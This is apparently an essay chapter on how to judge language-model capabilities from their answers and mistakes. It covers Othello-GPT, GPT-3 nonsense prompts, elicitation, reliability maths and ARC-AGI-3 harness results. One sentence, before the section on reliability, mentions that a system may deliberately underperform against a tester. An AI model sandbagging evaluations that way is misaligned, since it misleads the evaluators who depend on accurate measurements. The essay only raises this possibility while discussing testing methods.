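A tester can't try every alteration, but examining a model's internal workings can show which method it uses. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman asks whether language models rely on stored pairs of inputs and outputs or on representations, which are internal states that stand for features of a problem. Representations can help with new problems in the way that a map, unlike a list of memorized routes, helps someone find a route she has never taken.

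His main example is Othello-GPT, a small model from 2023 that researchers trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed moves such as "E6" and gave no information about the board or the rules. The model learned to continue games with legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. The researchers then retrained it with a quarter of the possible games left out and tested it on all of them. It still made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorized sequences.

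An internal state that carries information is a representation only if the system uses it. Yetman points out that his map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but he doesn't use that information to get around the city. To show that a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. The Othello researchers found a pattern of activity in their model that tracked which discs were on which squares. When they altered the pattern as if a disc had been flipped, the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. This showed that the model used the pattern, which no list of good answers could have established. But the result covers one small model and one game, and it doesn't show how a large chatbot answers questions about medicine.

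*Fragile Reasoning* is designed to apply this kind of evidence to altered questions. If a model solves a problem about Maya but fails the same problem about Priya, researchers can compare its internal activity in the two cases and look for where they diverge. That could show whether the model misread the problem, lost track of a quantity or got the arithmetic wrong.

Some sceptics accept that language models aren't exact tables but think they work by "approximate retrieval", grouping similar inputs and giving them similar outputs. Yetman illustrates this with a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of adjacent letters. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the program outputs *chaton*. Yetman replies that approximate retrieval still involves representation, because the program uses a stored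 representation of letter pairs.

That answers the sceptics' claim about representation but not the forecaster's question. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the same program would match it to *chaton* equally well. A system that has representations can still be using a shortcut if it represents spelling when the task requires meaning. Evidence from inside a model is most useful when it shows which features the model represents and whether the task depends on them.

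### Does it matter how the answer is produced?

Shieber describes the philosophical dispute with two comparisons. People on Block's side think intelligence is like a cold. Someone can cough and stay in bed without having one, because a cold requires a germ. Their opponents think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. It makes no sense to say that someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is only pretending to be fluent.

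The computer scientist Drew McDermott questions whether Block's machine is as stupid as it looks. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he supposes that scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could then convert the program into a table, so programmers wouldn't have to think up the replies. The table would be an "optimized" version of the program, much as a printed table of logarithms saves the work of calculating them. McDermott argues that anyone who would attribute mental states to the program should also attribute them to the table. He thinks Block's verdict seems obvious because people look at the simple search procedure and forget about the table's contents.

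*Behaviorism and psychologism* criticises Block on different grounds. It agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this.

The usual objection to crediting today's chatbots with mental capacities is "it's only predicting the next word". Grzankowski and colleagues call this a debunking argument, because it is meant to explain a model's behaviour in a way that leaves no room for a mental explanation. They argue that it succeeds only if the two explanations compete and the debunking one is better. Often the two are compatible. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of nerve cells why somebody reached for a glass, and most people don't conclude that the person wasn't thirsty. Similarly, a model might get good at completing text like "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by learning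 some logic.

Even where the explanations do compete, "next-word prediction" can't help anyone predict which problems a language model will solve, because it fits every answer the model gives, right or wrong. If the explanation is "it has learned to add", the model should also add new numbers correctly, which a tester can check. Grzankowski and colleagues think debunking works better against a chatbot's reports of conscious experience. Its training text is full of people describing their experiences, which could explain the reports whether or not the chatbot has experiences itself.

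### Capacity, understanding and consciousness

Grzankowski and colleagues judge claims about machine minds by how much the claims assume. They think it is reasonable to say that a chatbot knows or believes something, provided that this doesn't imply an inner life like ours, but they advise much more caution about consciousness. A forecaster needs to distinguish the two kinds of claim because most definitions of general AI are about what a system can do.

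Block argues that the method behind his machine could in principle give a robot every behavioural capacity that people have, because a person's senses can receive only finitely many distinguishable sequences of stimuli in a given time. A forecaster who uses the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work, would have to count such a robot as general AI even if it were no more intelligent than a toaster. She cares about tables and shortcuts because real ones cover only some cases, so a system that depends on them will fail at tasks that differ from those it has been tested on.

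Whether a forecaster needs to know if a chatbot "understands" depends on what the word means. If understanding is the ability to apply a concept correctly in new cases, it is a capacity, and the potemkin experiments test for it. If a system could apply every concept correctly and still lack understanding, then understanding makes no difference to the forecast date. Neither does consciousness, unless some of the tasks in the definition of general AI require it. Anyone who thinks they do should say which tasks, so that others can check whether machines are learning to do them.

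## What a chatbot's mistakes show

Neither a wrong answer nor a right one proves whether a chatbot has a capacity. People often forget this when they post a chatbot's mistakes as proof of what it can't do. In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it replied that the sun has one. People argued for two years about what that reply showed.

### The nonsense questions

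GPT-3 wasn't yet a chatbot and only continued text, so in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* Lacker started with OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five ordinary questions and their correct answers. The model correctly answered how many legs a frog has and who was president in 1801. It got four of five weight comparisons right, but answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker then asked about things nobody would write about. GPT-3 answered that a foot has two eyes, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Lacker concluded that it couldn't quite call a question nonsense or admit ignorance. He also warned that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically, and that his prompt contained no nonsense questions.

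Every answer in that prompt was confident, so the most likely continuation was another confident answer. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI changed the prompt to describe a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then began rejecting them.

Arram Sabeti tested a longer version of Cammarata's prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. At first it also rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both questions beginning with "How" in his prompt were nonsense. When he added two sensible ones, GPT-3 answered correctly.

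He then rewrote the nonsense examples from his prompt as sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" His totals leave these out, along with five other sensible questions that it answered properly. The model had learned something about nonsense from a handful of examples, but it had also learned to reject sensible questions that resembled them.

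The dispute revived in 2022, when the *Economist* published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that GPT-3 gave a date when asked about the transport of Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. A forum user called rictic replied that GPT-3 would reject such questions if the prompt told it to. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that the model was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. So he wrote questions that were unusual but mostly meaningful, and changed rictic's prompt to let the model also say "I don't know".

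GPT-3 answered seven of the 25 questions, five of them correctly. It responded "I don't know" to 14 and called the other four nonsense. Three of those four made sense, including one asking whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. The 14 included whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis published every question he had run with this prompt. He judged that GPT-3 told the three kinds of question apart better than chance, but certainly not reliably.

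A commenter on rictic's post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, argues that the new prompt also made the task easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a reader might start by giving a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. Being told that some questions will be nonsense might raise this to 1 in 3. To become 80 percent sure, the reader then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, compared with about 40,000 without the announcement. Two words that seldom appear together could be enough. Lacker's prompt therefore made GPT-3 look worse than it was, but success with Cammarata's prompt didn't show the understanding that Hofstadter found missing.

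Other commenters reported that by the end of 2022 ChatGPT could handle Hofstadter's questions without a special prompt. Testers now use nonsense that is harder to spot. BullshitBench has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One of them, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, asks how much of the variance in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70 percent of the time. Others still lagged in May 2026, when the chat version of GPT-5.5 objected clearly to 34 of the 100 questions and partially to another 39, according to petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*.

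Arena, which reports results for more than 80 models, thinks the ability to object to nonsense comes from particular training choices rather than from size or reasoning. *AbstentionBench* (2025) had likewise found that reasoning models failed on unanswerable questions. But all 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Exposing such a model would take questions like Davis's. Three language models, including a Claude model, mark the answers.

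### Gwern's rule

On 17 July 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern posted a rule for other GPT-3 users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate text. Gwern had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed. *GPT-3*, a post on writing fiction with the model, goes further and says a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

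As a matter of logic, no number of failures can rule out a prompt that nobody has tried. A forecaster works with probabilities, though, and failures can lower those. Suppose a system with some capacity succeeds on a share s of reasonable prompts, while a system without it always fails. If the prior probability of the capacity is p, then after n failures in a row it is

P(capacity | n failures) = p(1 − s)ⁿ / [p(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − p]

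If a capable system has a 20 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt (s), it has a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row and a 1 percent chance of failing twenty times in a row. The table starts from a 50 percent prior that the system is capable.

| Share of prompts on which a capable system succeeds | After 1 failure | After 5 | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
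| 20% | 44% | 25% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 44% | 26% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 49% | 45% | 27% |

One silly answer is weak evidence that a chatbot lacks a capacity in every row except perhaps the first, but twenty failures are strong evidence unless the capacity is very hard to bring out. Gwern's rule is a good approximation in the bottom row, where only one prompt in a hundred works. Anyone who still defends a capacity after twenty varied failures should therefore say that they are placing it in one of the bottom two rows.

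The calculation assumes that, if the system has the capacity, its failures are independent. They aren't if all the prompts share a flaw. For example, a user can set the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, to zero. The same prompt then gets the same answer every time, so asking twenty times gives no more evidence than asking once. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* points out that the model may then give a wrong answer every time even if other settings would almost always produce the right one. Asking all the questions in one session causes a similar problem, because after one absurd answer the model is continuing a text in which absurd answers are normal.

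Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that some shared flaw would make even a capable system fail every time. Twenty failures then lower the probability that the system has the capacity from 50 percent to 24 percent, rather than to the 1 percent they would if no such flaw were possible. A thousand more failures would lower it only to 23 percent. A tester therefore learns much more by varying the wording, examples and settings than by repeating the same prompt.

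The other half of the rule also needs care, because one success doesn't prove that a system knows anything. Somebody who answered Lacker's five weight comparisons by tossing a coin would get at least four right 19 percent of the time. Trying prompts until one works makes a lucky success more likely. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right on at least one of five prompts 97 percent of the time.

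### How a capable system can fail

Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the search for instructions, examples, tools or further training that bring out a model's capacity. Sabeti's hard-drive question is a simple case, in which two extra examples turned a failure into a success. The wording of a prompt is only one of the things that can hide what a model can do.

The form in which the tester wants the answer can also cause a mistake. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. A tester can ask the model which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or she can check which one the model gives a higher probability. To answer the question, the model has to judge the sentences as well as follow the grammar. Across six models, checking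 the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger gap. The researchers tested the basic and chat versions of three small open models on pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. When asked which sentence was better, the models averaged 56.1 percent on syntax, where guessing would give about 50. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell the good sentences from the bad using only the models' internal activity, and it scored 97 percent.

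The high score shows that the models' internal states contain the information, but not that the models can use it. A classifier can also pick up patterns that have nothing to do with the model, so He and colleagues also trained the classifier on random numbers and lowered its score if it did better than chance on them. They found that the chat versions did better than the basic ones when asked about grammar, although the classifier's scores on their internal activity hardly differed. Chatbot training had apparently made the models better at showing knowledge of grammar they already had.

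The way a program cuts text into tokens can also cause mistakes. A long number may reach the model in pieces of uneven length, which makes the digits hard to line up. GPT-3 did much better at arithmetic when users put commas in large numbers. Likewise, a model may miscount the letters in a word even if it can count, because it receives the word as one or two tokens instead of separate letters.

A limit on output length can also hide a capacity, because it may leave a model no room for intermediate steps. Too little computation inside the model can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as often as the user allows. In one test, somebody put glow sticks in jars to make lamps but had to get larger jars, and the model had to complete the sentence by naming what was too big. With the same sentence, it favoured "jars" after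 a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

A model can make mistakes even when it has learned a method that would give the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf discuss small models that researchers trained on modular addition, the kind of sum in which five hours after ten o'clock is three. These models had already developed a general method but still failed on new sums because answers they had memorized earlier interfered with it. Their scores improved after further training removed the memorized answers.

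### Fair comparisons with people

People who compare a chatbot's mistakes with human performance often test the two differently. The psychologist Chaz Firestone made this point in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). As Hu and Levy explain, he argues that a fair comparison has to control the conditions on both sides. The study of nested clauses, in which the people had practice and feedback but the models didn't, shows how much such differences can matter.

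Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are biased in how they judge language models. Psychologists who study people routinely consider whether nerves or confusing instructions caused a bad result, but researchers who study language models tend to be suspicious only of good results. Millière and Rathkopf suspect the motive is a reasonable wish not to treat machines as people, but they argue that a bias against machines doesn't correct the bias towards seeing them as human. They also object to dismissing a model's success merely because its method differs from ours.

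The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees about failures. Hu and Levy quote his claim that when language models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". A tired person may recover from a slip given more time, but Katzir thinks extra time and resources don't help a language model, because it always computes its probabilities in full. This is true of a single prediction by an ordinary model, but not of a system that can write out its reasoning or repeat its internal processing, as the glow-stick example shows. Most people who talk to a chatbot in 2026 use a system that can do at least one of these.

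### When an excuse can be tested

Sceptics rightly worry that if every failure can be blamed on the prompt, nothing could count against a claim that a model has some capacity. By the balancing rule, someone who gives a model's failures no weight can't count its successes as evidence either.

A dispute about analogies, which Millière and Rathkopf describe, shows how an excuse for a language model's mistakes can be tested. Webb and colleagues had reported that language models do as well as the average person on puzzles that involve changing one string of letters in the same way as another. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do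 badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. If they are right, a model with an interpreter should do well on the rearranged puzzles, and a model without one should do badly on other tasks that need as much counting, even if they involve no analogy.

A claim of hidden capacity is testable if the person making it says in advance what is blocking the capacity, what would remove the obstacle and roughly how much the score should rise. The tester should choose a prompt using one set of questions and measure the score on another. Some of the new questions should be ones where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, like Davis's question about the muses. It also helps to give the same assistance to a system known to lack the capacity. If that system improves just as much, the assistance is probably supplying the answers.

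The amount of help also matters. A few examples in a prompt can hardly teach a model what nonsense is, so if they are enough to make it reject nonsense, it probably had most of the ability already. Training on a hundred thousand examples, however, could create the ability. Anyone who says that a model could do a task "with the right elicitation" should therefore say how many prompts, examples or hours of training they mean.

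When a better prompt fixes some answers, the tester also has to rerun the questions the model had already got right and count any new failures. In the comments on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, one reader found that GPT-3 dismissed as nonsense a question about the size of the house where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Another reader had the model generate twenty answers to each question and keep the one it rated most probable. GPT-3 then replied, sensibly, that there was no record of the house's size, but it also rejected a question about whether ten elephants would fit in a Tesla, which it had answered correctly before.

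These checks assume that nothing in the system is working against the tester, but a system may also underperform deliberately.

### Lacking a capacity and using it unreliably

The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. GPT-3 gave four confident answers that contradicted one another. A model that sometimes gets such a question right might do so by chance, or it might have an ability that works only some of the time. A tester can find out by asking many new questions of the same kind and checking whether the model does better than chance.

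Unreliability does less harm when somebody can check the answers. Suppose a system solves a kind of problem on 20 percent of independent attempts. If a computer can check the solutions, ten attempts will produce at least one correct solution 89 percent of the time. This is how an unreliable system can contribute to mathematics or programming. The same system is useless if nobody can tell the right answers from the wrong ones, as may happen with medical advice.

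Unreliability also does more harm in long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish only 36 percent of jobs. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 82 percent. A chatbot that seems almost perfect in conversation may therefore be unable to do a day's work without supervision, even though it can do every part of it.

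A forecast of when an AI system will first do something, such as prove a famous conjecture, depends mainly on whether systems can do it at all. Silly mistakes matter little if one success in a thousand attempts is enough. A forecast of when AI will do most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter, also depends on reliability. For the second forecast, a mistake that frustrates an ordinary user is relevant evidence even if a clever prompt would have avoided it, because most workers won't know the prompt. The prompt is still relevant to the date, because a developer may be able to build it into the next version.

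It is harder to tell whether a persistent kind of mistake comes from unreliability that will fade or from a missing capacity. Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued about this in 2022. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander recalls that Marcus had published lists of questions that GPT models got wrong, and that later models soon got most of them right. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

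Old examples can't settle the argument, because developers may have fixed them one by one. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* raises this suspicion and retests questions that GPT-3 had got wrong in January to see whether OpenAI's staff had corrected the answers. A better test is to write new questions of the same kind after each model comes out. If the model fails these as often as earlier models failed the originals, Marcus is right about that kind of mistake, however many of the published examples it now gets right.

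## From conversation to other abilities

Even if fresh questions confirm that a chatbot can explain, argue and answer as well as its transcripts suggest, it would need other abilities to count as general AI, such as learning an unfamiliar job or keeping a project going for weeks. A chat doesn't show these abilities, but people are used to judging them from conversation because that works fairly well with other people.

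### Why talk is a good guide to people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many kinds of mental tests. This pattern helps an employer estimate a candidate's other abilities from a conversation in an interview. If r is the correlation between conversation and another ability, the best simple guess is that someone z standard deviations above average in conversation is r × z standard deviations above average in the other ability. For example, if the correlation were 0.6, a person two standard deviations above average in conversation would typically be 1.2 above average in the other ability.

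But the formula holds only for the population in which r was measured. Health and schooling affect most of a person's abilities at once, and anyone who has learned to talk has also spent years handling objects and dealing with other people. A language model learned to talk from text, without those years of experience. It may have the other abilities anyway, but the correlation among people is no evidence that it does.

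In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed out that when a person passes a law exam, we assume she can also handle many related tasks that weren't on it, but a model's training may have fitted it closely to the kinds of question in the exam. They also warned of a "Chauncey Gardiner effect", named after a film hero whom people take seriously only because he looks like someone they should. They nevertheless thought the most important parts of general AI had already arrived, because models could handle almost any topic and pick up a new task from a description.

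Some human knowledge seldom gets written down. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models learning from written rulings, which leave out some of the judges' real reasons. Another commenter describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models for a picture of a possum with several body parts labelled. They drew the possum well but generally attached the labels at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. A small child wouldn't do this, having learned where ears are long before reading about them. A third commenter, who works on computer vision, thought the problem was how companies attach image components to language models, and expected them to fix it within one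 to three years.

The breadth of language models is still real. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that they regularly draw reasonable conclusions in most of the areas that people can reason about, which no earlier kind of AI could do. It also says that they have limitations people don't have, and an interviewer used to people won't think to check for these.

### What people expect after seeing an answer

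Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, on subjects ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements.

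For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's expectations, and showed participants more of those. A final test on 492 pairs suggested that people generalise in fairly regular ways. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a method that used only whether the answer was right.

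People also react more to mistakes than to right answers. BERT's average predicted chance of a changed belief was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour had little effect on people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer had more. That makes sense for human test-takers, since somebody who fails the easy question will probably fail the hard one too. The same reasoning works poorly for AI systems if, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports, the tasks that are hard for people aren't generally the ones that are hard for AI.

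Some of the expectations were badly wrong. People who saw the model Llama-2 work out a household's spending correctly became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic sum, but it got the sum wrong. It correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to pick out the clearly immoral act from two short stories. It also kept track of who was playing where in a football match and then failed an almost identical question.

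Vafa and colleagues prove that a more capable model can perform worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong. She trusts the first model only with arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes.

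To see whether this happens with real models, they compared eight of them, using a score for how well people's confidence matched the answers:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the probability people gave that the answer was correct, and α sets how much trusting a wrong answer matters. Vafa and colleagues then rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 did best. With α = 99, which suits a user who relies on a model only when she is 99 percent sure it is right, GPT-4 came last. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

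The ranking makes that conclusion look firmer than it is. At α = 99, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the top model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. Because wrong answers carry so much weight at this setting, these scores imply that people would have given either model's wrong answers a little over a 60 percent chance of being right, perhaps two points more for GPT-4. BERT supplied these beliefs in place of real participants, and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs, so the gap could be due to chance. The excessive confidence in both models' mistakes is more worrying than the gap between them.

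All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's habits to change as they got to know chatbots. Later work on the problem includes *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for how predictable a model's scores are. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that social scientists who use language models in place of human participants make a similar mistake. They expect a model that matches people's answers in one experiment to match them in related ones. The paper cites a review of 53 such studies, only one of which had compared the model's predictions with people's on new scenarios.

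### Abilities that rise together

Abilities do correlate across language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the methods psychologists use on human test scores to hundreds of models. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on the same regularity to put models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. Roughly, it assumes that

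score of model m on test b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. Each model gets one value of C for all tests, which would make little sense if strength on one test went with weakness on another.

This doesn't show that any one model has balanced abilities. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, training a model with more computation and text usually raises its scores on nearly everything. The table shows three invented models, with scores out of 100.

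| Model | Conversation | Programming | Learning a job over weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Medium | 70 | 40 | 2 |
| Large | 90 | 60 | 3 |

The correlation between any two columns is exactly 1, yet the large model is nearly useless at the last task. Correlation depends on whether scores rise and fall together, not on how high they are. If all three models had scored zero on the last task, that column would have had no correlation with the others, and a factor study could not have used it. This could happen with real abilities, such as long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

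The correlation does support the more modest inference that a chatbot that talks much better than its predecessors has probably improved at other things too. Even this can fail between models of similar quality, just as shoe size is a poor guide to reading ability within one school class. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly report on the Arena, covers the rankings for 23 to 29 November. None of OpenAI's models was in the top ten overall, but four were in the top ten for building web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, which found Knuth's routes, came seventh overall but wasn't in the top ten for web pages. The rankings come from users' votes, which measure preference more than ability, and many of the gaps are within the margin of error. Still, someone who used the overall top ten to choose a model for building web pages would have missed OpenAI's four.

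### Puzzle games without instructions

Early in 2026, learning simple games was one of the clearest gaps in language models' abilities. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of such games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine things the player has already learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from books would not help. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs, so trying everything until something works scores poorly.

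People could solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent.

These models could write software and solve hard mathematics problems, and a person with those skills would manage at least some of the games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but scored poorly on the games. Part of the trouble was the harness, the code that runs the model. When OpenAI used one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions, the score tripled. With the new harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

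GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. On a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent the same day. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, not the 99.9 percent that many people used.

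Much of the apparent inability to learn was therefore a failure to remember. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. But memory can't explain all of the improvement, because the best score on the Standard harness also rose from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in about six months.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the systems could finish. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. That baseline is the median for only those people who completed the level, so beating it is harder than beating the average player.

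A sceptic who cited the March scores was right about the gap, but it closed much faster than those scores suggested. The same thing had just happened with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In March, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* treated broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems as separate challenges, because models that scored above 90 percent on many knowledge tests still scored below 20 percent on those puzzles. By July the best models had passed 90 percent on both kinds of test.

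Closing one gap doesn't necessarily close the others. The foundation suspects that developers, intentionally or not, prepared models for its first two tests by training them on huge numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it describes how Google's Gemini 3 named the right colours for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. Developers could do something similar with games, and Astra's scores don't rule this out. Astra's big improvement on the games also evidently didn't carry over to everything else. TNW reports that when the company Artificial Analysis ran its own broad set of tests, Astra got the same overall score as the model it replaced. It gave false answers less often and did better on long office tasks, but worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

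### Half the time and four times in five

Unevenness also makes it hard to say how long a task a system can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with an eight-hour horizon at 50 percent success fails about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day.

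The horizon at 80 percent can be far shorter. Suppose every minute of a task carries the same small risk of a mistake that ruins it. Then the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. If h is eight hours, the system succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about two hours and 35 minutes, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of seven minutes.

METR fits a different curve, which can fall more or less steeply as tasks get longer:

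P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 80 percent horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/β). If h is eight hours, this horizon is four hours when β is 2, two hours when β is 1, and half an hour when β is 0.5.

A low β means task length poorly predicts which tasks the system will fail. One would expect a low β from a system with uneven abilities, because it fails some short tasks that need an ability it lacks and completes some long ones that don't. In an extreme case, 30 percent of tasks at every length need something the system can't do at all. The system can still have a long horizon at 50 percent success but none at 80 percent, because it succeeds on at most 70 percent of tasks of any length.

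### The argument that general AI already exists

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that language models are uneven but still think they are generally intelligent. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." On their view, a machine needs breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, along with real depth in each. They argue that it doesn't need perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either. It also doesn't need to think the way we do or be more intelligent than we are.

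Chen and colleagues use inference to the best explanation. We infer that other people understand from what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, because intelligence best explains this behaviour. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. Chen and colleagues think current models have reached the first two of their three tiers of evidence, ordinary conversation and expert performance. The third, according to Johnson, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which we don't expect of most people. Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of making a new demand whenever a model meets the old one.

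The accusation is fair against anyone who said beforehand that a particular test would settle the matter, but it doesn't apply to ARC Prize. When it launched the games, ARC Prize said that even a perfect score would not prove general AI, and it said the same after Astra's results.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin criticises the comparison with people in the comments on Daily Nous. He argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know, including what kind of thing produced the behaviour. A glance is enough to recognise real fruit in a grocery shop, but not if you know that many people have worked hard to make convincing fakes.

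In an invented example, a test-taker could pass a difficult exam through either broad ability or preparation that fits only this kind of exam, and either would lead to a pass 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, so a pass doesn't change their relative probabilities. Before the exam, the probability of narrow preparation might have been 5 percent for a human stranger and 50 percent for a model whose developer spent heavily on such exams. We can therefore reasonably conclude that the person has broad ability and remain unsure about the model, without any prejudice against machines.

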